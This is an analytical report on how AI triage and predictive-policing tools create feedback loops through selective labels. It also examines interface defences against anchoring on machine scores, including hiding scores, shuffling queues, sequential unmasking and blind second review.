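Ish, Ettinger and Ferris (2021), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Intelligence Analysis*, recommend that agencies regularly re-evaluate software that prioritizes information for analysts, because the world changes after they deploy it. Kent Police in England have done something like this with a tool that predicts whether officers will solve a minor assault or public order case. The tool uses eight facts about the case, including whether there is a named suspect and whether the victim supports prosecution.

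In *The Evidence-Based Investigative Tool (EBIT)*, McFadzien, Pughsley and colleagues (2020) first tested the tool on 931 past cases. Police had solved 26 (4%) of the 642 cases it would have closed. The paper reports a false-negative rate of 3%, which is 26 out of all 931 cases. But police had solved only 139 of the 931, so the tool would have closed 19% of the solved cases.

For a later test, McFadzien and Sherman (2021), in *Hold them or fold them*, sent 788 randomly selected cases for full investigation, whatever the tool recommended:

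| Tool's recommendation | Cases | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate | 360 | 19 |
| Close | 428 | 3 |

Elusion was 0.7%, with a 95% interval of about 0.1 to 2%. Recall was 86% (19 of 22), but with so few solved cases the true figure could be from about 65% to 97%.

Investigating a case is a stronger test than rereading its file, because it can turn up evidence that the file lacks. But the result depends on officers having worked as hard on cases that looked hopeless as on the rest. It also measures whether police could solve a case, not whether the case was dangerous. An intelligence agency that copied the method would have to investigate hundreds of people picked at random from its low-scoring tips, which would be intrusive and expensive.

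The FBI has rechecked cases that people closed, which tests the staff rather than a machine score. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General describes an internal FBI review of counterterrorism assessments closed between 2014 and 2016. The review found problems with the quality or completeness of 6% of a group of these assessments, though the inspector general criticized how the FBI conducted it. GAO (2026), the audit agency of the US Congress, reports that the Justice Department also audits a sample of national security assessments at each FBI field office about every four years. GAO describes these audits as a compliance check, so they may reveal little about missed threats.

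US airport security has compared its officers' choices with random selection. According to GAO (2013), a 2011 study found that officers trained to spot suspicious behavior were 4 to 52 times more likely than random selection to identify high-risk passengers, such as people with fraudulent documents. GAO considered the results inconclusive. Even if they were right, they wouldn't show how many such passengers the officers missed, because:

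recall = share of passengers referred × how many times better than random the referrals are

If officers referred one passenger in 1,000 and did 52 times better than chance, they would catch about 5% of the high-risk passengers and let the other 95% through.

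## How analysts' attention shapes what the model learns

The model ranks the items, analysts read from the top, and engineers retrain the model on the analysts' decisions. If a threat goes unread, the model can get worse at finding the next one. Ndichu and colleagues describe training on analysts' past decisions as common in software that filters security alerts, and the FBI's tip model also learned from data that earlier reviewers had generated.

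Selective labels are labels that exist only for the items people chose to examine. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) gives the example of bail, where a court finds out whether a defendant would fail to appear only if the judge releases that defendant.

### Counting unread items as harmless

*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) uses this formula for a selective label:

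Y = Z × Y*

Y* is the truth (1 for a threat, 0 for a harmless item), Z is 1 if someone examined the item and 0 if not, and Y is the label in the training data. A threat that no one examined gets the same label as a harmless item.

For items with features x, the share with a "threat" label is:

P(labelled a threat | x) = P(threat | x) × e(x)

Here e(x) is the chance that a real threat with features x gets a label, which *A recent survey on instance-dependent positive and unlabeled learning* calls the propensity score. Suppose 1% of tips about explosives and 1% of tips about poison are real. If analysts read 80% of the explosives tips and 20% of the poison tips, and recognize every real threat they read, then 0.8% of explosives tips and 0.2% of poison tips are labeled as threats. The retrained model scores poison tips about a quarter as high as explosives tips. If analysts then read only 5%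 of the poison tips, the labeled share falls to 0.05%, although poison plots are as common as before.

Engineers could leave unread items out of the training data instead. This would give the right rate for both kinds of tip if analysts chose at random which tips of each kind to read. But an analyst may open a low-scoring tip for a reason missing from the model's data, such as a colleague recognizing the caller. Labeled low-scoring tips would then be more dangerous than unlabeled ones. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that ignoring such hidden reasons leads to inaccurate predictions and misleading evaluations.

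Evaluations are less reliable because an agency usually tests a new model on data it collected while using the old one. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, calls this the core problem in judging whether a new system would improve on current decisions.

### Reading where past finds were made

Suppose an agency receives 1,000 tips about explosives and 1,000 about poison every day, and 5% of each kind are real. Analysts can read 100 tips a day. So far they have found six explosives plots and four poison plots, a difference due to luck. The table shows the average totals after ten more days under three ways of dividing the reading between the two kinds.

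| How analysts divide their reading | Explosives plots found | Poison plots found | Explosives share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally | 31 | 29 | 52% |
| In proportion to past finds | 36 | 24 | 60% |
| Only the kind with more past finds | 56 | 4 | 93% |

The lucky lead persists if analysts read each kind in proportion to past finds, and reading only the leading kind makes it look like overwhelming evidence. Analysts find 50 new plots in all three cases, so their precision doesn't reveal the problem. But when they read only the leading kind, people planning to use poison have no chance of being caught.

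Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) analyzed this process mathematically in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*. In their model, an officer patrols one of two areas each day and chooses which by drawing a ball from an urn, where each area has its own color. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of that color goes into the urn.

When both areas have the same crime rate, the share of balls for area A eventually settles at a random value from a beta distribution:

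density of final share x ∝ xᵃ⁻¹(1 − x)ᵇ⁻¹

Here a and b are the starting numbers of balls for areas A and B. With one ball each, every final split is equally likely, so there is a 20% chance that one area ends up with less than a tenth of the patrols. With 50 balls each, the final share is very likely to be between 40% and 60%. A large, balanced set of past cases therefore gives some protection against a lopsided split, but an agency is unlikely to have one for a new threat.

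If the crime rates differ, the area with the higher rate eventually gets all the patrols. The chance that the next new ball belongs to A is:

n(A)λ(A) ÷ (n(A)λ(A) + n(B)λ(B))

Here n is the current number of balls for an area and λ is its crime rate. If areas A and B have equal numbers of balls and crime rates of 10% and 11%, B gets 52.4% of new balls. This increases B's share of patrols, which in turn increases its share of the next balls.

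The shift toward B in this example would be very slow. By a rough calculation that ignores chance, B would hold 90% of the balls only after A's count had grown about 3.5 billion-fold. The shift would be much faster if the rates differed more or the model discarded old data. It could also be much faster in a ranked queue, where the cut-off can exclude a whole kind of tip at once, whereas in the urn model both areas keep getting some patrols.

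### The dispute over predictive policing

In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac tested whether real police data could produce such a loop. They applied a published algorithm from the company PredPol to drug crime records from Oakland, California. Police had made about 200 times more drug arrests in two groups of neighborhoods than elsewhere, while a national health survey suggested that drug use was fairly even across the city. The algorithm mostly selected neighborhoods already overrepresented in the records.

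Lum and Isaac then simulated 2011 day by day. They assumed that police would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and fed those extra crimes back into the data. The algorithm's forecasts concentrated increasingly on the places it had already selected. Because the 20% figure and the deployment were both hypothetical, the simulation shows how the feedback loop could work, but not how strong it is in practice.

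PredPol replied that it doesn't predict drug crimes because police can enforce drug laws selectively, according to Mic's *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*. In HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum answered that crime reports can also be biased because some communities report more crime than others. She added that even representative data would become unrepresentative if police found extra crime in the targeted places.

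Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, examined a randomized trial in three Los Angeles police divisions. Each day, officers received a map of 20 small target areas, randomly assigned to come from either an algorithm or a human analyst. Officers made roughly twice as many arrests in the target areas on the algorithm's days as on the analyst's. But arrests per reported crime were no higher on the algorithm's days, and in one division they were lower, at 8.5% compared with 14.9%. The racial makeup of those arrested didn't differ significantly. Brantingham and Mohler co-founded PredPol.

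The trial is good evidence that the algorithm didn't immediately skew arrests. It provides little evidence about a slow feedback loop, because it compared individual days and didn't track whether the forecasts drifted away from the true pattern of crime. The algorithm also used reports of burglary and car theft, which mostly come from victims. Brantingham and colleagues say that pessimism may be warranted if the data consist of arrests or crimes that police pursue at their discretion.

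The two sides therefore disagree less than it seems. The risk depends heavily on whether new data come from the places where officials chose to look. Labels from a triage queue come from the items analysts chose to review, so they are more like Oakland's drug arrests than Los Angeles's burglary reports.

### From biased reading to biased collection

*The AI Learns to Lie to Please You* (Stray, 2023) discusses intelligence recommenders, which choose reports for an analyst who hasn't typed a query. Many commercial recommenders treat a click as a sign of value. If an agency's recommender did the same, it would take reports that analysts had clicked partly because they were at the top and recommend them to colleagues. A few early clicks could lead a whole group of analysts to read about the same topic.

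Analysts may also help decide what the agency collects. An analyst who mostly reads about couriers who travel may ask for more data on phones that travel. The new reports would make traveling couriers look even more important, and the agency would never collect data that might reveal a courier who stays home. Stray expects this feedback loop to be slower than the one driven by what analysts read, but perhaps more consequential.

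Stray draws a parallel with intelligence on Iraq's weapons before the 2003 invasion. Paul Pillar argued that policymakers' repeated requests to look in certain places produced so much reporting about those places that the problem seemed bigger than it was. The influence in that case was political pressure, not a recommender, but Stray argues that anything that affects where analysts look could have a similar effect.

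Stray infers this from research in other fields, on music, social media and simulated users, rather than measuring it, and he acknowledges that it is hard to tell how much real recommenders change people's preferences. He proposes that people regularly rate the quality of a sample of the output, and that engineers train the recommender to predict both those ratings and clicks. The ratings would take skilled staff time, and he notes that they could make the system no less biased than a careful human analyst.

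### Weighting labels by their chance of being read

Engineers can correct for uneven reading by giving each label a weight of 1 ÷ p, where p is the chance that analysts would examine that item. This is inverse-propensity weighting. In training, the model minimizes:

Σ (over items read) error on the item ÷ p

The same weights give an estimate of how common each kind of threat is:

estimated number of threats = Σ (over threats found) 1 ÷ p

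Suppose analysts read 90 of 1,000 explosives tips and find nine plots, then read 10 of 1,000 poison tips and find one. The unweighted counts make explosives plots look nine times as common as poison plots. Weighting divides each count by the share of tips read, which gives an estimate of 100 plots in each category (9 ÷ 0.09 and 1 ÷ 0.01).

The correction requires no extra reading, but it makes the estimates noisier. If 10% of poison tips are real, there is a 35% chance that none of the ten tips read will be real, which would give an estimate of zero. Finding two real tips would give an estimate of 200.

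Ensign and colleagues use a version of this correction that discards some discoveries instead of weighting them. If police visit area A 90% of the time and area B 10%, engineers keep 10% of the crimes that police discover in A and 90% of those they discover in B. In simulations based on Oakland, the correct share of patrols for the busiest area was 56.7% in one comparison and 61.0% in another. Without the correction, the urn model sent all patrols there. With it, the share settled near the correct figures. PredPol's algorithm also moved close to them, although its forecasts remained noisy. But the correction discards a lot of data. If crime rates were equal and patrols were split 90/10, engineers would throw away 82% of the discoveries.

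Neither version works if p is zero. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that people always make the same choice in cases that look clear enough to them, so those cases never appear in the labelled data. A tip that always falls below a fixed cut-off has the same problem, as does information that the agency never collects. Weighting also assumes that, among items with the same recorded features, whether an analyst reads an item is unrelated to whether it is a threat. That can be false when an analyst chooses items on a hunch that isn't recorded.

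Engineers also need to know p. They can estimate how often analysts look at each rank by swapping neighboring items at random, as search engineers do, or they can choose p themselves by picking some items at random.

### Reserving part of the queue

According to *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025), the usual policy of always investigating the highest-scoring cases can make learning inconsistent, meaning that the model may never approach the right answer, however much data it receives. The paper proposes investigating high-scoring insurance claims most often but not always, and giving even the lowest-scoring claims a small chance of being investigated.

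In a queue of N items, if analysts can read k and reserve m of those places for random picks, each item outside the top k − m has this chance of being read:

p = m ÷ (N − k + m)

With 4,300 tips, 500 readings and 50 random places a day, p is 50 ÷ 3,850, or 1.3%, and each random label gets a weight of 77. If one in 1,000 of the lower-ranked tips is real, analysts will find a threat through the random places about once every 20 days, after 1,000 readings. That is hard to justify by itself, but one label can also raise the scores of many similar tips later, though a model may need several examples first.

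Active learning tries to reduce how many items people must read by asking them to label those likely to teach the model most, often the ones near the cut-off. Ndichu and colleagues cite a simulation in which this made labels about three times as efficient. They also cite a 2025 system that learns when to pass an alert to an analyst. It cut these referrals by 37% in a test with simulated feedback and an undisclosed baseline.

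In *STRAL*, Ndichu, Ozawa and their colleagues (2026) counted both the gains and the losses from retraining. Their software monitors the scores for changes, then requests labels for up to 50 recent alerts, half near the cut-off and half with the highest scores. On two sets of alerts, it reduced false alarms from 14 to 11 and from 6 to 5 without losing any detections.

The results were much more mixed on a stream of about 845,000 alerts, of which 16,077 were important. After 2,000 labels, the share of important alerts that the software detected rose from 36.1% to 40.3%, but false alarms rose by 151%. The updated model detected 3,000 important alerts that the original had missed, but missed about 2,300 that the original had detected. Each update trained only on the newest labels, which may have made the model worse on older kinds of alert.

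A safeguard prevented those losses by rejecting updates that made the model do worse on earlier examples, but it also left the original model's decisions unchanged. At a minute per label, the 2,000 labels used without the safeguard would have taken analysts about 33 hours. The 3,550 labels used with it would have taken 59 hours and produced no improvement. The experiment also assumed that every label was correct and arrived immediately.

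This method doesn't deliberately sample from the bottom of the ranking, where a novel threat is most likely to be. According to research cited in *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018), uncertain items help a model adapt to small changes near the cut-off, while random items are better at revealing changes far from it. An agency worried about novel threats should therefore probably fill some places in the queue at random, even though analysts will find nothing in most of those items.

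### Labels from outside the queue

The feedback loop is weaker when labels don't depend on an analyst having read the item. For example, a company may discover that hackers have broken into its network, or another agency may arrest the subject of a low-scoring tip. Engineers can then label the original item as a threat if the agency kept it.

Ensign and colleagues extended the urn model to include crimes that residents report. If λ is A's true share of crime, its final share of patrols is:

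x = (1 + κ) ÷ 2 − √(((1 + κ) ÷ 2)² − λκ)

Here κ is the combined rate of reported crime in both areas, times the weight given to reports, divided by B's lead over A in discovered crime, times the weight given to discoveries. Suppose the crime rates are 10% in A and 30% in B, so that A should get 25% of patrols:

| Weight on outside reports | A's final share of patrols |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 5% |
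| 50% | 18% |
| 90% | 24% |
| 100% | 25% |

If the areas have equal crime rates, giving any weight to outside reports eventually leads to an even split. These figures assume that residents report crime in proportion to its true rate. That assumption is optimistic for intelligence work, where outside labels are rare, often late, and more common for some threats than others. For example, victims will notice ransomware because it locks their files, but they may never notice a spy copying them.

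Having analysts read every item also weakens the feedback loop, but the score can still influence their labels. In Bono's phishing trial, analysts who saw the software's verdicts agreed with nearly half of its mistaken "benign" ones. If engineers had retrained the software on those analysts' answers, these mistakes would have been labelled as correct in the training data.

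## Hiding scores, shuffling order and reviewing blind

Besides retraining the software to rank items differently, an agency can change what analysts see when they read them. It can hide the score, shuffle the items analysts are about to read, or ask analysts to record a judgment before they learn what the software or a colleague concluded. These changes are easy to program, but they remove information that may be useful or make reviews take longer.

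### The pull of a displayed prediction

Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2013) found in *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?* that people tend to move their ratings toward a predicted rating they have just seen. In one of their experiments, described in *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects*, 206 people watched the same sitcom episode and rated it on a five-star scale. Most of them also saw a message that a recommender system expected them to give it 1.5 or 4.5, a number the researchers had assigned at random.

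| When people saw the prediction | Average rating, low prediction | Average rating, high prediction | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before watching | 2.78 | 3.48 | 0.70 |
| After watching | 2.88 | 3.43 | 0.55 |
| Before watching, with a warning that the system was at an early stage | 2.83 | 3.08 | 0.25 |

People who saw no prediction gave an average rating of 3.22. Whether people saw the prediction before or after the episode made no significant difference, so the prediction probably affected them while they were choosing a rating. Hiding a triage score until an analyst finishes reading may therefore achieve little unless the analyst records a judgment before the score appears.

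The warning seems more promising, since the gap in that group wasn't statistically significant. But the difference between gaps of 0.70 and 0.25 could also be due to chance, with a rough 95% confidence interval of −0.2 to 1.1. If such a warning works, it might also make analysts discount scores that deserve some weight.

In another experiment, 61 people rated jokes after seeing a real recommender system's predictions, some of which the researchers had raised or lowered by up to 1.5 points. Ratings moved by about 0.35 points for every point the researchers added or subtracted. The experiment found no sign that small errors were harmless.

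These people were rating their own enjoyment, which has no right answer, and nothing depended on what they chose. An analyst judging a tip can check the score against its text and has a strong reason to get the judgment right. The effect may therefore differ in size in triage, although its direction matches what Howard and colleagues found with labels on pairs of faces.

### Showing less of the score

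An agency could keep the score but display it less precisely. *Reducing Recommender System Biases* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2019) compared seven ways of displaying predicted ratings, using predictions raised or lowered by one star. The table shows how much higher people's ratings were, relative to the system's original prediction, when they saw a raised number than when they saw a lowered one.

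| Display | Gap |
|---|---|
| Precise number | 0.80 |
| Vague number | 0.77 |
| Stars only | 0.67 |
| Stars with a number | 0.60 |
| Precise graphic | 0.49 |
| Vague graphic | 0.48 |
| Binary recommendation | 0.45 |

No display removed the bias, and making the number vaguer hardly reduced it. Graphics did significantly better than numbers in this experiment, but not in a follow-up that also used altered predictions. In the follow-up, the gap averaged about 0.75 when people answered in the same format as the prediction and 0.52 when the formats differed. An agency that displays scores from 0 to 100 might therefore do better to ask analysts for a decision, such as "escalate" or "close", than for their own score on the same scale.

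Color bands can also mislead analysts about how much scores differ. With a boundary at 0.80, scores of 0.79 and 0.81 get different colors, while 0.81 and 0.99 get the same one. Haim and Vaithianathan found that the child-protection teams they studied were more likely to investigate reports just above the boundary between orange and red than reports just below it, although the risk was nearly the same.

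Analysts can still see an item's rank in a sorted list when its score is hidden. Dror and Wertheim concluded that rank influenced fingerprint examiners more than scores did. In their third experiment, however, examiners spent longer on true matches with higher displayed scores, while position had no significant effect on time. To remove the software's influence, an agency would probably have to both hide the scores and shuffle the list.

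Bono's phishing trial can't show whether hiding the software's verdicts is enough, because Bono doesn't report how many threats analysts missed when they saw sorted e-mails without the verdicts.

### The objection that a good score is evidence

Hiding a score also deprives analysts of whatever the software got right. Dror and Wertheim acknowledged this problem in fingerprint searches, writing that it would be very simple to give examiners the candidates in random order, but "far from clear if that is warranted" until researchers know whether the ranking helps examiners more than it biases them.

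Forensic scientists have had a similar argument about other kinds of information. Some crime laboratories show fingerprint examiners the prints and nothing else about the investigation, and critics object that context makes decisions more accurate. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* describes Bill Thompson's reply. He used a mathematical model of the decision to show that if irrelevant information leads examiners to accept weaker evidence of a match, the risk of convicting an innocent person can rise markedly.

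Thompson's reply is convincing for irrelevant information, such as photos of a murder victim, but a triage score is usually relevant. The case for hiding the score is strongest when the software computed it from the same text the analyst is about to read, because the analyst may otherwise count that text twice. The case is much weaker when the score draws on records the analyst has no time to search, as the Colorado child-protection scores did.

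Bono's trial gives a rough idea of how much hiding verdicts increases false alarms. Among e-mails the software had marked benign, analysts who didn't see the verdicts raised about 14 extra false alarms for each extra threat they caught, but they also read the e-mails in a different order.

### Shuffling the items selected for review

When an agency shuffles a queue, the software still selects the k highest-scoring items, but analysts receive them in random order, so an item's place gives no hint of its score. Tiredness and a preference for early options can still affect judgments, but they now affect items at random instead of always counting against those with lower scores.

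The cost is delay. An urgent item is equally likely to be in any of the k places, so the average number of items that analysts read before they finish it is:

(1 + 2 + … + k) ÷ k = (k + 1) ÷ 2

For one analyst who reads an item a minute, the delay to the highest-scoring item would be:

| Items shuffled together | Average wait | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (sorted queue) | 1 minute | 1 minute |
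| 20 | 10.5 minutes | 20 minutes |
| 100 | 50.5 minutes | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 500 | 4 hours 10.5 minutes | 8 hours 20 minutes |

A four-hour delay in reading a bomb threat could be disastrous. The agency could send the few highest-scoring items to analysts immediately and shuffle the rest, or it could shuffle items only within blocks of 20. Analysts would then know that the first items were the ones the software scored as most dangerous, but they couldn't tell from position which items within a block scored higher.

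Shuffling the k selected items keeps their average wait at (k + 1) ÷ 2 places, but on average items in the top half of the ranking wait longer and items in the bottom half wait less. A novel threat that barely made the cut-off, at rank 480 of 500, would reach an analyst about 230 places sooner on average.

Shuffling works only if analysts finish the list. If they have time for 400 of 500 shuffled items, the highest-scoring item has a one-in-five chance of going unread. The agency would have to select no more items than its staff can read even on a bad day.

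Shuffling also doesn't get the unread items read, because the software has already excluded them from the list. An agency can get some of them read by adding a few at random, as it might to improve retraining. Shuffling would then stop analysts from recognizing the added items by their position.

Stewart and Kukucka cite fingerprint examiners who want laboratories to remove the score and shuffle the candidates. The evidence from fingerprint work doesn't settle whether this would help. In Dror and Wertheim's second experiment, shuffling increased misses and, on lists of ten, false identifications. It didn't increase misses in their third. But the examiners had no reason to think the lists were in random order, so the experiments show what happens when people trust a misleading ranking. A fair test of the defence would involve telling examiners that the order meant nothing.

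A more ambitious approach is to order items to offset the influence of one decision on the next. According to Alvarez and colleagues, Echterhoff and colleagues found that college admissions officers favored applicants who followed weak ones, and proposed an algorithm that arranges applications to counter this effect. A tip line could try the same, but it would need a way to tell when an analyst's standard had drifted, and its staff rarely learn which tips were real.

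### Evidence first, machine's answer second

Forensic scientists have developed a compromise between showing information and hiding it. In linear sequential unmasking, proposed in the letter *Context Management Toolbox* (2015), examiners study the crime scene evidence and record their observations before they look at anything from a suspect.

In 2004, FBI examiners matched a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, an Oregon lawyer who had nothing to do with them. A search of a huge fingerprint database had turned up his print, which was very similar. *Biased and Biasing* reports that the Justice Department's inspector general found circular reasoning had contributed to the error, and that the FBI Laboratory put more emphasis on a linear approach partly in response. Circular reasoning here means that the suspect's print influences what examiners think they see in the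 mark from the crime scene.

*Linear Sequential Unmasking–Expanded (LSU-E)* (Dror and Kukucka, 2021) extended the method to expert decisions in general, including those that don't involve comparing evidence with a suspect. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* gives LSU-E's three criteria for ordering information: experts should start with what is least biasing, most objective and most relevant. A pathologist, for example, should examine the body before reading anything about the death.

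For a tip, the procedure might be:

1. The analyst reads the tip without seeing its score or rank.
2. The analyst records a judgment and the reason for it.
3. The software reveals the score.
4. The analyst may change the judgment, but the original stays on file with the reason for the change.

If AI drafts a summary of each call, as Patel described, the analyst should start with the recording or transcript, because the software has already selected what to emphasize in the summary.

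The record from steps 2 and 4 would also show how often scores change analysts' minds, and engineers could retrain the model on the first judgments, which the score hadn't influenced. *De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems* (2014) likewise stresses preventing anchoring when people give their ratings.

The research behind sequential unmasking provides stronger evidence that bias exists than that the method reduces it. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* cites a review that found 29 studies in 14 forensic disciplines showing an influence of confirmation bias. Those studies are good evidence that context affects examiners, but they don't show how much more accurate examiners become when a laboratory controls the order of information.

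Dror and Wertheim noted in 2011 that searching a database of millions of prints is more likely to find a close match from the wrong person, so examiners may need a stricter standard. The field's standards group, its main professional body and dozens of laboratories they had looked at did not seem to offer guidance on this.

### Making people commit or slow down

Experiments on AI advice have tested parts of this procedure. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tried designs that made people decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, wait for it, or ask for it. People relied less on wrong suggestions than when they simply saw the suggestion with an explanation. But they gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced this reliance most, so an agency's staff might look for ways around them.

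Rastogi and colleagues (2022) found in *Deciding Fast and Slow* that giving people more time reduced anchoring on an AI's prediction. Because people can't spend longer on every case, they proposed giving the extra time to cases where the AI was least confident. That would help with novel threats only if the software's confidence was low for unfamiliar cases.

Committing first can also make people ignore good advice. Physicians in Everett's trial made worse final decisions when they answered before seeing the AI's analysis. The Colorado child-protection teams that discussed a report before seeing its score rarely changed their minds afterward.

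The extra steps also take time. Suppose a team reads 500 tips a day at a minute each, and revealing the score and confirming the decision adds ten seconds per tip. The team can now read only 429. If the threats were spread evenly over the 500 tips, analysts would have to recognize 82% of the threats in the tips they read, up from 70%, to find as many as before. The team would lose less if the 71 unread tips contained few threats, but those are the lowest-ranked tips, where novel threats are more likely to be. The team could save much of the time by revealing the score only when it differed sharply from the analyst's judgment.

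### A second reader who doesn't know the first answer

In blind second review, another person judges the item without knowing what the first reader decided. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* reports that fingerprint examiners were likely to abandon their own previous judgment that two prints matched when researchers led them to believe that an earlier match of those prints was a mistake. Software that rereads tips can have a similar weakness if it is shown how the first reader flagged them.

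If each reader recognizes 70% of the threats they open, and their mistakes are independent, at least one of two readers will recognize 1 − 0.3² = 91%. But reading everything twice uses up the time for half of the items. Suppose the top half of the list contains a threats and the bottom half contains b:

threats found by reading the whole list once = 0.7 × (a + b)

threats found by reading the top half twice = 0.91 × a

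Reading twice is better only if b is less than 0.3 × a, meaning that the ranking has put most of the threats in the top half. That may be true of familiar threats.

The second reader helps less with novel threats because colleagues with similar training tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose a fifth of novel threats look harmless to everyone, and each reader recognizes 87.5% of the rest. One reader still finds 70% of novel threats, but two find only 79%. Reading twice is then worthwhile only if b is less than an eighth of a, which is unlikely for threats that the software ranks badly. An agency worried about novel threats would usually do better to read more items once and keep blind second reviews for a small sample, or for tips that an analyst is about to dismiss despite some doubt.

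### Effects on the detection chain

None of the experiments described here tested these defences on intelligence analysts working through a ranked queue.

| Defence | What it can improve | Main cost | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding the score | Judgment of opened items | Lost information and more false alarms | Security analysts who saw no verdicts, but whose misses Bono doesn't report |
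| Shuffling | Opening and judgment of lower-ranked items above the cut-off | Delay to urgent items | Fingerprint examiners who didn't know that lists were shuffled |
| Judging before seeing the score | Judgment of opened items | Extra time and neglect of good advice | Physicians and child-protection teams |
| Blind second review | Judgment of opened items | Up to twice the reading | Fingerprint examiners influenced by an earlier decision |

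No defence in the table changes which items clear the cut-off. In the invented example that introduced the detection chain, a novel threat had a 0.2 chance of clearing the cut-off and a 0.07 chance of being detected overall. If analysts opened every selected item instead of half, the overall chance of detection would double to 0.14. If they also judged every item perfectly, it would rise to 0.20, and the other 80% of novel threats would still go unread.
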